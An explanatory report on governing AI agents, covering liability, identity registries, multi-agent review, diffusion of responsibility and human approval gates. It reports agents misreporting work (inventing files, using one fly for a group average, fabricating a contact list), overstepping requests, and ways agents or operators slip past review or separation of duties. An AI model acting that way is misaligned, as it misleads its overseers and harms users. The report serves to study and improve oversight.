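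Arbel and colleagues argue that this is not enough, because the people behind an agent often cannot foresee or prevent what it does. They compare it to a legal system that could hold only Walmart responsible when a Walmart employee commits murder. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because an operator has more control over an agent than Walmart has over an employee. The operator can change the agent's instructions, take away its tools or stop using it. Making the operator pay even when it was careful would still compensate the victim, and would discourage the use of agents for work they often get wrong. DeBardeleben adds that liability is mainly "a postmortem fact" unless it leads to controls, such as narrow permissions, before the agent acts.

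The search for a responsible person can also fail. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that earns enough to pay for its own server and keeps running after its owner dies. Other owners may hide behind anonymous companies. When a ship causes damage and its owner is out of reach, maritime law lets a court seize the ship and sell it to pay the claim. A court could likewise seize an agent's funds or its registration.

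The ship comparison is probably the best argument for giving agents assets of their own, because it does not depend on deterrence. Whether the money comes from selling a ship or from an agent's assets, the victim gets paid as long as the assets exist and the court can reach them.

### Starting again under a new name

Penalties on people rely on what Leibo and colleagues call "identity friction", which means that people find it hard to change their face, fingerprints and acquaintances. But the operator of a banned AI agent can copy it and register the copy under a new name, much as the owners of a failed business sometimes start a "phoenix company" to escape its debts.

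*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models when an agent's reputation is enough to keep it honest. In simplified form, cheating pays if the gain exceeds the total of the business the agent loses by starting again, the cost of a new identity and any deposit it forfeits. If an agent with a good record expects to earn $6,000, one with no record expects to earn $1,000, and a new identity costs $100, then cheating costs the agent $5,100. A $10,000 fraud therefore pays unless the agent would also forfeit a deposit of more than $4,900.

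A good record raises both sides of this comparison, because customers trust a reputable agent with larger sums, which it could steal. A large deposit deters fraud but makes honest work more expensive, since the money can't be used for anything else. The model assumes that the agent weighs gains and losses over time. If the agent is too simple to do that, the model describes the operator's temptation instead.

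Public registries already make it easy to create identities for AI agents. ERC-8004, a proposed standard for the Ethereum blockchain, lets anyone register an AI agent and lets others leave feedback on it. An updated version of *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) reports 530,266 registrations by 1 September 2026 and 505,567 pieces of feedback, which came from only 21,872 addresses.

*AgentValve* (2026) reports a search for reviewers whose accounts were first funded from the same source. The search flagged 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum and 90.6% on Base, another blockchain, as possible members of coordinated campaigns. Removing their feedback would have left 86.8% of the rated agents on Base with no feedback. Shared funding does not prove that reviewers are working together, but a customer would be unwise to rely on these ratings.

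Non-transferable credentials would solve part of the problem. The *Singapore Consensus* recommends credentials that an agent cannot pass on, and Leibo and colleagues discuss "soulbound" identifiers that stay with one holder. These would stop a banned operator from buying another agent's clean record, but not from registering a new agent. To address new registrations, Reid and colleagues propose at most one root credential for each human principal, with every agent visibly linked to its principal. A platform could then ban the person behind the holiday lets, and any new agent of theirs would be visibly linked to them.

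Such a system needs reliable identity checks on people, and Reid and colleagues note that these are hard to provide on a large scale. It can also identify the wrong person, because an operator may pay someone else to register. If companies can hold root credentials too, a banned operator can get around the ban by forming another company, unless the registry checks who owns it.

Tying agents to people also reduces those people's privacy. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese system that verifies an agent's owner without revealing the owner to the businesses the agent deals with. One government body knows who the person is, and another knows which agent belongs to which pseudonym. A legal authority can identify an agent's owner only by compelling both to disclose what they know. The researchers, some of whom work for bodies that run the system,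 acknowledge that a state able to compel both can identify anyone. The system checks a person's identity only once, and the owner then links each new agent separately, so banning one agent would do little unless the ban also covered its owner.

*How to Count AIs* is less clear about privacy. It says that A-corps would publicly tie actions to known people, but also that a customer would not usually need to learn who the owner is.

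### Rules and standards in 2026

China has gone furthest in setting national standards for agent identity. In June 2026 it released a series of standards on how agents identify themselves, find one another and use tools (Li, 2026, *China unveils national AI agent standards to accelerate interoperable AI ecosystem*). Ma's *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布* describes the standards as technical guidance and lists identity codes and identity management among their subjects. The national system that He and colleagues describe was due to open in the third quarter of 2026.

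Singapore published a model framework for AI agents in January. According to *Trust Without Trusting* (2026), the framework calls for each agent to have a verifiable identity and a record of who authorised its actions.

American work is at an earlier stage. In February, the standards agency NIST published a draft, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could apply to agents. NIST also launched a wider programme on agent standards that month, according to SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026).

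In April, Otsuka and colleagues found no federal law on AI identity in the United States. The EU had designed its digital identity wallet for citizens, and its AI Act did not settle who is responsible when an agent exceeds its instructions. They also found no technical standard that covered an agent from registration to retirement. The largest gap was in chains of delegation, where one agent passes a task to another, which passes it on again.

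None of these measures creates anything like an A-corp. *Law at the Speed of AI* (November 2026) finds that no AI system has legal personhood anywhere, and that current law attributes what AI systems do to existing legal persons. A Canadian tribunal took this approach in *Moffatt v Air Canada*, when it refused to treat the airline's chatbot as separate from the airline.

A rough version of the proposal may not need new legislation. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that the agreement governing an ordinary limited liability company can already give legal effect to an algorithm's decisions. Wyoming and Tennessee also recognise organisations that run on software rules. But without the registry and the duty to check credentials, incorporating agents in these ways would not make them any easier to identify.

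### What incorporation leaves to the owner

An A-corp would give a victim a lasting defendant with a known name and perhaps some money. Nobody would need to decide whether the old and new versions of the holiday-letting agent were "the same". But a defendant is useful only if it can pay, and Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability, under which the owner normally loses only what is in the A-corp.

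The limit weakens deterrence as well as compensation. If one fraud in ten leads to a judgment, and the court takes all $30,000 that the A-corp owns, the expected penalty is $3,000, so a $4,000 fraud is still profitable. A larger fine would make no difference because the A-corp has no more assets. If the updated agent had taken 20 false deposits, its customers would have lost $80,000 and could recover at most $30,000 from the A-corp. The owner might also have withdrawn the profits before anyone complained.

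*From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) raises this problem as an objection to AI personhood in general. Limited liability already encourages people to take risks at others' expense, and AI agents can make contracts on behalf of people without any new legal status.

Arbel and colleagues would let courts use existing rules to hold an A-corp's owner liable if the owner puts too little money into it, mixes its funds with personal ones or uses it to hide fraud. An owner who ordered the fraud, or who negligently created a harmful agent, would also remain liable. Arbel and colleagues are willing to widen these exceptions, or to drop limited liability altogether, if experience shows a need.

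As a more direct safeguard, Leibo and colleagues suggest requiring an agent to have registered capital or insurance before it can trade. They base this on the *peculium*, a fund that a Roman slave owner could set aside for a slave's business dealings. For the holiday lets, an insurer might ask how many deposits the agent handles in a day and who tests each update, and charge more if nobody tests them.

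The owner would still have to choose a managing agent, provide enough capital and notice when something goes wrong. If a customer's losses exceeded the A-corp's assets, a court would have to ask whether the owner had done these things properly, much as it would for a company that used the agent without an A-corp. The A-corp is most useful when the owner is dead, abroad or hidden, and least useful when the owner is a solvent company that the customer can already sue.

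## Responsibility inside teams of AI agents

Under separation of duties, a clerk who enters a supplier's invoice for $8,000 can't also approve the payment. A manager must approve it, which protects the company against both mistakes and fraud. Because the manager did not prepare the payment, she may notice that the company has already paid the invoice. If the clerk invented the supplier, the manager gains nothing by approving the payment and could lose her job for it.

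The rule works because the manager has her own judgement and interests. Two instances of one model provide little separate judgement, and even agents running on different models may share a goal that favours approval, for example if the operator has told both to clear every outstanding invoice by Friday.

An agent may also get around the rule by asking another agent to take an action that only the second agent has permission for. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem when the second agent assumes that the request is legitimate. Reid and colleagues consider language models especially prone to it, because their training generally doesn't teach them to question whoever sends an instruction. If agents can launch other agents, the one that enters payments might create its own approver. Software can prevent this by checking permissions again at every sensitive action, and by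 giving a new agent only some of the permissions of the agent that launched it.

### How often two reviewers miss the same fault

Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of faulty invoices. Both miss 1% if their errors are independent, and 10% if their errors are identical. Most pairs fall somewhere in between, and Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the exact formula. If the reviewers miss fractions *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the faults, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, the share that both miss is:

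*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) × √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. If each reviewer misses 10% of the faults, the two square roots multiply to 0.09. A correlation of 0.5 then gives 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055, so both reviewers miss the same 5.5% of the faults. The second reviewer catches only 45% of the faults the first one misses, compared with 90% if their errors were independent.

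Several teams have measured this correlation for recent models. Gorbett and colleagues asked 15 open-weight models, which anyone can download, whether claims were true, and found an average correlation of 0.25 between two models' errors. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 15 models available in mid-2026, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found an average correlation of 0.46 on a mix of older tests and 0.38 on a harder one. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found a correlation of 0.39 among nine somewhat older models that judged how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one contradicts the other.

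| Errors of the two reviewers | Correlation | Faults that both would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 1.0% |
| As in Gorbett and colleagues | 0.25 | 3.3% |
| As in Chen, harder test | 0.38 | 4.4% |
| As in Kohli | 0.39 | 4.5% |
| As in Chen, older tests | 0.46 | 5.2% |
| Identical | 1 | 10.0% |

The last column applies the measured correlations to reviewers who each miss 10%. None of the tests involved invoices, and the correlation can vary a lot between tasks. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three older models that forecast events had a correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 typical of human forecasters.

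Choosing a reviewer from a different developer helps less than one might expect. In Chen's tests, the correlation was 0.53 between models from the same developer and 0.46 between models from different ones, and on the harder test the two figures were nearly equal. The three most correlated pairs in Kohli's panel all came from different companies. Using better models may not help either, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors.

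A reviewer whose errors are more independent may also make more errors. If two reviewers each miss 10% of faults and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both miss the same 4.2% of faults. If the company replaces one of them with a model that lowers the correlation to 0.26 but misses 15% of faults, both miss 4.3%. Gorbett and colleagues found something similar when they used simple classifiers to read models' verdicts from their internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of classifier, that share rose slightly.

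### Nine agents and one sepsis classifier

A second check can miss a fault when agents make correlated errors, even if every agent does its job. A fault can also get through because no agent is responsible for dealing with it. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that teams of AI agents could behave less ethically than a single agent on the same model. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) investigated why.

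In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, because 28 of the 100 patients in the final test had sepsis and the budget covered treatment for only 14. The agents had to decide how many missed cases to accept to save money.

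A second task set up a similar conflict for a program that recommends news articles. At most 5% of its 50 recommendations could be misinformation, but the recommendations had to attract 5 million views in total, and the most popular articles were mostly misinformation.

The researchers gave each task either to a single agent or to a team of one project manager and eight programmers. The manager split the work into eight parts, one for each programmer. The programmers could not message each other, but everyone could read the shared files. All nine agents in a team ran on the same Claude model. The researchers repeated each arrangement about 30 times with each of five models.

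The safety score was the share of sepsis cases the program caught, or the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation. The table shows how many percentage points lower the team scored than the single agent.

| Model | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |

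Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other. An operator therefore can't predict a team's behavior from tests of a single agent, or even from tests of the same team on different work.

In a third set of tasks, single agents and teams of 11 or 12 agents wrote consulting proposals on subjects ranging from waste management at a car plant to ways around sanctions. An AI judge rated the ethics of each proposal from 1 to 7. Teams on Opus 4.1 did clearly worse than a single agent. With prompts that put business first, teams on Opus 4.7 scored 0.5 to 1.2 points lower than a single agent, depending on how the researchers handled missing scores. The gaps were smaller for the other models.

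### Measuring diffusion of responsibility

Diffusion of responsibility is psychologists' term for the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to someone else. John Darley and Bibb Latané studied it in 1968 among bystanders to an emergency. In the sepsis team, a programmer responsible for the code that reads patient records might see that the finished program sent most sepsis patients home, but report only that the record reader worked.

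To measure this, Srinivasan and colleagues had another Claude model read the transcripts of every run. It recorded whether any agent had tested the complete program on real data, whether any had seen it harm patients, and whether any had then tried to fix it. It also noted when an agent said somebody else should fix the problem or argued that it didn't need fixing. The model had to support each finding with a quotation from the transcript. With Mythos Preview, teams tested the sepsis program less often than single agents did, discovered harm less often, and were less likely to attempt a fix when they discovered it.

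The researchers then estimated how much of the gap these behaviours explained. Averaged over the five models, the single agent scored 24 points higher than the team on the sepsis task. Adjusting for testing, discovery and attempted fixes reduced the gap to 4 points, so the three behaviours accounted for 84% of the original gap. On the news task they accounted for only 16% of a 12-point gap, and that could have been chance. Teams discovered harm in only about 7% of runs on the news task, compared with 27% on the sepsis task.

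The 84% figure does not prove cause, as the researchers acknowledge. They assigned the arrangements at random but not the behaviours, so a run that was more cautious for some other reason might have both tested more and treated more patients. The model that read the transcripts also had access to each run's outcome, which may have influenced its judgement even though it had to provide quotations. Still, diffusion of responsibility is a convincing explanation for much of the sepsis result, while most of the news result remains unexplained.

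Operators often want agents to keep to their assigned tasks. The agent that removed a stranger from a gym's waitlist did harm by going beyond what it was asked to do, and training agents to take more initiative could produce more such cases. The team's problem was that nobody had made any agent responsible for the safety of the finished program.

### A safety lead and a written specification

Srinivasan and colleagues tried several remedies that a human manager might think of first. They gave the team a group chat. They also required a reviewer to approve each part, using dedicated reviewers, programmers who reviewed each other, or the project manager. None of these reliably closed the gap, even when the researchers told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety, or requiring them to report concerns to the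 manager, didn't reliably close it either.

Reid and colleagues cite a similar result for teams with a planner, an executor and a critic. A flawed plan in the first step was the best single predictor of failure, and later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors.

Two other measures helped more. In one, the manager made one of the eight programmers the safety lead, responsible for the finished program and authorized to change any file. In the other, the manager wrote a safety specification for the whole system before dividing up the work, and shared it with everyone. The table shows the average gain over the ordinary team in percentage points.

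| Arrangement | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Safety specification | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead and specification | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| Single agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 12.4 |

On the sepsis task, having a lead was enough on its own for teams to match a single agent on average, though it helped some models much more than others. The specification seems to have made agents' decisions more cautious, but it barely changed how often they tested the program or discovered harm. This may be why the two measures worked best together. On the news task, having a lead made almost no difference on its own, and both measures together closed about two-thirds of the gap.

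Treating every patient would catch every case, but at an average cost of $4,000, so the remedies raised the safety score partly by moving the team towards a more expensive choice. The researchers used the single agent's choice as their target, but a hospital might set a different one. The study covers only Claude models, and two of its four authors work at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

### One agent for everyone, or one for each user

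The sepsis team had a single principal. When several people's agents share a calendar or a budget, each agent has its own principal, and there may be no manager to appoint a lead. Paliskara and colleagues (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared a single agent that served every user with a team in which each user had their own. They tested five frontier models in 77 scenarios, spread over four settings:

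- users who ran computing jobs from one budget;
- a clinic with a shared appointment calendar;
- a group that placed a joint order or made a joint booking;
- programmers whose changes had to join a shared codebase before a release deadline.

In one of the computing scenarios, four users had 92 jobs that needed nearly three times the available budget. An agent serving all four could compare the jobs and start the most important ones, while separate agents had to negotiate.

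Teams did worse than the single agent in all four settings. In two of the settings, their performance collapsed when the agents could not message each other. Teams that could exchange messages did better, but still substantially worse than the single agent. In the group orders and bookings, the single agent fulfilled a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did. Some of these requests concerned health, such as a need to eat early because of a medication schedule.

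Much of the trouble with orders and bookings came from timing. In at least 94% of completed orders, somebody had sent the user's request to the agent that placed the order. But the message had reached that agent's context in only 47% to 67% of cases, depending on the model, because agents often placed the order before reading their messages. Agents that had the request in context honoured it 56% to 68% of the time, compared with 19% to 36% for those that did not.

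The agents also interfered with each other. In 65% to 77% of team runs, at least one agent made a change that went against the user's request, such as removing an item the user had asked for. With the two Claude models, more than half of the runs included an invented claim about a person. An AI judge identified these claims, and the researchers did not check its decisions against human judgement. They also did not establish that either behaviour caused the worse results.

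They then reran orders and bookings that had failed. With Claude Opus 5, plain reruns honoured the request 46% of the time. Letting only a lead agent check out made almost no difference, at 47%. The lead could still check out before reading what the others wanted. When the software blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, the figure rose to 73%. Having a lead helped in some other settings.

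A shared agent can't be fully loyal to both sides of a negotiation, a drawback that the group's results don't capture. Buyers and sellers usually want separate lawyers because each wants an adviser on their side. A shared agent therefore suits colleagues who share a budget better than strangers who are bargaining. Someone must also have the authority to appoint the agent, which is unlikely on the open internet.

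### False consensus on review panels

A company that doesn't trust one AI reviewer might appoint a panel and follow the majority. Reid and colleagues warn that the panel can reach a false consensus, in which the agents agree on a wrong answer and reinforce it. They describe two ways this happens. Agents that share a model, training or instructions may make the same mistake separately. Agents that discuss a case may also conform, because developers train language models to be agreeable to users, and this agreeableness carries over to conversations with other agents. Each agent that conforms makes the majority look more convincing to the rest.

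Secret voting stops judges from conforming to each other, but their errors can still be correlated. Kohli's nine judges never saw each other's answers, and their errors had a correlation of 0.391. Kohli estimates the number of independent votes in a panel of *k* judges as *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*), where *ρ* is that correlation. By this formula, the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and even an unlimited number of judges at the same correlation would be equivalent to only about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas independent judges would almost never have been unanimously wrong. Asking the judges to reason step by step before answering made their errors more correlated.

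Panels of people did better, with ten people equivalent to about four to six independent votes. But Kohli defined the right answer as the majority view of 100 people, which probably makes people's errors look more independent than they are.

A majority vote can also be less accurate than the group's best member. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a vote among 15 models that was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model alone was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the vote often didn't select it. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

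Discussion can make matters worse, as Reid and colleagues illustrate with the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a chat. In 2025, an agent running on OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts for an event. When o3 asked a Claude agent to find the list, the Claude agent created an empty file with a matching name. Other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist. The mix of models did not prevent the mistake, because all the agents relied on the same false evidence.

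To reduce conformity, Reid and colleagues suggest hiding the other agents' answers during the first vote, changing the order in which agents speak, limiting how much of the discussion they see, and adding an agent whose job is to disagree. For shared errors, they recommend using different models and prompts. *Scaling sameness*, a post by Gradient Institute, the organisation behind their report, argues that operators should test agreement between agents instead of trusting it. An operator can add known faults to the work a panel reviews and count how many it misses.

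Gorbett and colleagues offer a test for shared errors that doesn't require known answers. The operator asks two reviewers about a claim and its exact opposite, such as "this invoice is for more than $10,000" and "this invoice is for $10,000 or less". If both reviewers accept both claims, they must have made the same mistake. The test gives only a minimum for shared error, because it misses cases where both reviewers confidently accept the false claim and reject the true one. These checks would be just as useful for a panel of AI agents that reviews evidence about other agents.

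### Choosing a second reviewer for AI agents

The measures companies use with human teams that carry over best to AI agents are those that fix who may do what. For example, payment software can refuse an invoice that lacks a second authorised approval, whichever models the agents run on. Giving one named agent both responsibility for the result and the power to change it also worked well in the sepsis team, particularly with a written specification. It worked less well on the news task and hardly at all for group bookings, so an operator should test it on the intended task. Group chats and peer review were unreliable, and adding more reviewers of the same kind helps little.

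Different information may make a second opinion more useful than a different model would. Even trivial differences can change how a group of agents behaves. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents divided their requests between two options. When every agent in a group saw the same random number, 160 of 216 requests went to the first option. When each agent saw a different number, 158 did, but the requests were spread more usefully within the groups, and nine of the 24 groups completed all their jobs.

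Delivery records can help an agent detect a false invoice, but a random number can't. If the first agent sees only the invoice, the second could compare it with the order, the warehouse's receipt and the supplier's bank details on file. It might then catch a fraud that any model would miss if it saw only the invoice. The second agent should also have its own instructions, so that it isn't trying to clear the same backlog as the first.

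Some faults will still get past every model. These are the best reason to involve a person, who also has a job and a reputation to protect. How much a person adds depends on how often they miss the same faults as the agents. Comparing people with other people, or models with other models, doesn't measure that overlap. A person's contribution also depends on which cases they see. If the manager receives only the invoices the agents disagree on, she will never see the faults that both agents missed, so she also needs a random sample of the invoices that both approved.

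## Human approval of what AI agents do

An approval gate is a point at which an AI agent must wait for a person to permit its next action. For example, a manager may have to approve a payment before the agent sends it. Coding agents often have approval gates before running a command or deleting a file. When OpenAI announced an agent mode for ChatGPT in 2025, it told users "you're always in control", partly because the agent would ask permission before consequential actions.

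Requiring human approval helps only if the person would refuse a bad action. People who receive many requests tend to stop paying attention to what they approve, a problem called approval fatigue. Even an attentive reviewer may not be able to tell from a request or a finished result whether the agent is doing the work properly.

### One fly in place of the group

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, describes a computational biology laboratory that tests AI agents, including Claude Code and Codex, on ordinary research tasks. The lab's biologists and computer scientists run the agents under fixed conditions and examine the results and records once the work is finished, rather than approving each action as it happens.

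One task concerned fruit flies that moved while a small light turned on and off. Tracking software had estimated each fly's speed in every video frame. The agent was supposed to average each fly's speeds with the light on and with it off, then average those figures across the group. It produced a tidy file with figures within the permitted tolerance.

When the team reviewed the agent's steps, they found that it had used one fly with plenty of data to represent all the others. That fly's speeds happened to be close to the group average. Ryo, the lead researcher, called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong." With a different batch of flies, the same shortcut could have given a wrong answer.

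In another task, the agent had to work out when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging through the air. Ryo could check part of this on a graph. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so one leg's line should rise as the other's falls. But he also described an error that would not show on the graph. Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one frame, while the code still runs and the graph still looks plausible.

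Passi and Singh explain such failures as "delegated discretion". Someone who gives an agent a goal delegates both the actions and the judgement about which procedure to follow. The scientists wanted an average, and the agent decided what counted as a reasonable way to get one. A reviewer therefore has to check the method as well as the result, and the result may not show which method the agent used.

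Scientists can limit that discretion by specifying the method in advance. The laboratory's team debated how much to specify, because a very detailed prompt could "smuggle a solution" into the test. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly better with a detailed prompt than with a sparse one, but it used more computing and so cost more. For everyday users, writing out every step would defeat much of the purpose of having an agent.

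Human approvers can also read the records of what the agents did, if they have time. Passi and Singh cite a test in which a system of five agents answered a question about the birthplaces of US presidents. To produce a one-line answer, the agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read.

These episodes come from one laboratory, so they show how an error can escape notice but not how often that happens. An approval gate would probably not have caught the one-fly shortcut. The agent would have asked permission to run a script, and to notice the shortcut, the reviewer would have had to read the script closely and know how the laboratory normally averages data across flies.

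### How approving an agent differs from supervising an employee

A supervisor usually checks a new employee's work closely, learns what the employee gets wrong, and then checks less. The employee works slowly enough to be checked this way, and often asks for help when unsure. The supervisor has usually done the same job and may still do some of it. An AI agent may take thousands of actions a day, explain all of them fluently and make few mistakes. Meanwhile, its reviewer may gradually stop doing the kind of work the agent does.

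Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that these conditions wear down the abilities a reviewer needs. They summarise this as "oversight degrades the overseer." Their position paper relies on other researchers' measurements, and the evidence is stronger for some of its claims than for others.

The evidence for approval fatigue among users of AI agents is fairly weak. Much of it comes from software companies and users' own accounts, and one source is an online encyclopaedia with an anonymous author. There is better data on older systems. For example, Ancker and colleagues found in 2017 that clinicians became less likely to accept a computer's reminders as they received more of them. That differs from approving everything, but it also suggests that people pay less attention to each message when there are many.

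In a small test by Kabir and colleagues, programmers overlooked wrong information in ChatGPT's answers 39% of the time, and they trusted the answers partly because of their polished style. Models have improved a great deal since then, but their remaining errors may be just as well written. Agents can also give false accounts of their work. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents hid a failure by inventing files or replacing a source they couldn't reach.

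Rare errors are hard to catch because people come to expect none. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* cites flight-simulator studies in which pilots made errors about 55% of the time when an automated system missed a problem or gave a faulty prompt, even though they had the information to notice the failure. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) describes an online fact-checking experiment in which people made less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction.

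The best evidence of lost skill comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues studied doctors who perform colonoscopies (bowel examinations) at four Polish centres. Before the centres introduced an AI system that points out suspicious growths, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without the AI. The study compared different patients at different times, so something other than lost skill may explain part of the drop.

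Mitchell and colleagues also cite an experiment in which 54 people wrote essays while researchers recorded their brain activity. Those who used ChatGPT showed weaker connections between brain regions. This suggests they were less engaged while writing, but not that they had lost the ability to spot a mistake.

Neither study followed people who approve agents' actions, so the claim that this work in particular erodes their skills is a reasonable but untested inference. So is the claim that training agents on people's approvals may teach the agents to write plans that tired reviewers accept. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) examined how software developers oversee agents and noted that research on real workplaces is only beginning. According to Mitchell and colleagues, these developers tended to assume that an agent would do what its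 plan said and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Samir Passi worked on this study, the position paper and the laboratory report, so the three are not independent sources.

A mathematical model in *The Institutional Window* (2026) describes how skill might fade as agents improve. It assumes that people gain skill when they work through a case in which the AI failed, and lose skill when they leave cases to the AI. The share of cases that people must work themselves to keep their skill constant is:

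*h* = *γ* / (*φπ* + *γ*)

Here *π* is the AI's failure rate, *φ* is how fast people learn from failures and *γ* is how fast they forget. If *φ* is 20 times *γ*, people must work half of the cases when the AI fails 5% of the time and 98% of them when it fails 0.1% of the time.

The result depends heavily on how much people learn from checking correct work. The paper shows that *h* still rises as the AI improves unless people learn exactly as much from a correct case as from a failure. But if they learn half as much from a correct case, the required share in this example rises only from 8.7% to 9.1%, so a company could keep its reviewers skilled by having them do about a tenth of the work.

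### What it costs to keep a reviewer checking

Even a skilled reviewer needs a reason to check. Suppose that checking an action takes time and effort that the reviewer values at *c*, that an error occurs with probability *e*, and that checking raises the chance of detecting it by *d*. If the only reward is a bonus for each caught error, a self-interested reviewer will check only if the bonus is at least *c*/(*e* × *d*). With *c* = $1 and *d* = 0.8, the minimum bonus is $25 when 5% of actions are wrong and $1,250 when 0.1% are.

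The larger bonus does not make reviewing more expensive on average, because the operator pays it less often. In both cases the expected payment is $1 per action, the same as the cost of the check. But at an error rate of 0.1%, someone who checks 50 actions a day would earn a bonus about once every five weeks, and few people would work for such infrequent pay. A reviewer could also collect every bonus by rejecting everything, so the operator would have to charge reviewers for false alarms.

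Employers often pay reviewers for correct results without finding out whether the AI or the reviewer was responsible for them. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School modelled this arrangement, and Wharton Human AI Research's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises their findings. In the model, a reviewer can make no effort and pass on the AI's answer, which is nearly always right. As the AI's error rate falls, the pay needed to make effort worthwhile rises in inverse proportion. Bastani and Cachon call this the human-AI contracting paradox.

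In the illustration, checking raises the chance of a correct result by *e* × *d*, so the reward for a correct result must also be at least *c*/(*e* × *d*). But the operator now pays this reward for almost every action.

| Share of actions that are wrong | Minimum reward | Average cost per action, paying for caught errors | Average cost per action, paying for correct results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $25 | $1 | $24.75 |
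| 1% | $125 | $1 | $124.75 |
| 0.1% | $1,250 | $1 | $1,249.75 |

In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) generalize Bastani and Cachon's result to any pay that depends only on whether results are correct, including pay based on spot checks or on agreement with other reviewers. They prove that as the AI's error rate *e* approaches zero, the pay needed to sustain a given level of effort grows without limit. If pay is proportional to the number of correct results, a fall in the error rate from 5% to 0.1% multiplies the minimum pay by 50. For more elaborate schemes, the proven minimum grows only with the logarithm of 1/*e*, and the same fall multiplies it by about 2.3 for a reviewer who is indifferent to risk.

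A company facing such costs might reasonably delay adopting better AI, do without reviewers and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people alert. These predictions assume that reviewers care only about money and effort. Many people take pride in careful work, although the fact-checking experiment suggests that they too may relax when the AI seems sure.

The proofs also assume that pay cannot fall below zero, which leaves out the threat of losing a job. In the example, a reviewer saves $1 by skipping a check, so a penalty of more than $1,250 for a missed error would deter skipping even at an error rate of 0.1%, and most jobs are worth more than that. But the employer has to discover the missed error and then decide whether the reviewer was careless, since even a reviewer who checks everything misses one error in five.

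Yin and colleagues propose planting known errors among the real cases and paying reviewers a bonus for each one they correct. If 2% of the cases contain a planted error, a bonus of $62.50 makes checking worthwhile however good the AI is, at an average cost of $1 per case. Airports similarly add fake images of weapons to X-ray scans of luggage. Planted errors also give reviewers practice and let an employer measure how many they miss.

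The planted errors have to look like real ones, or reviewers will learn to look only for them. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing mistakes that the AI made in the past. With agents there is an extra danger that a reviewer may approve a planted request, such as one to delete a database. The software must ensure that an approved planted request is never carried out.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people in charge must be able to:

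- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system safely.

The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. The provider can build them into the system or leave the organisation using the system to carry them out. Article 14 generally doesn't require a person to approve each action. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, border, migration and asylum work.

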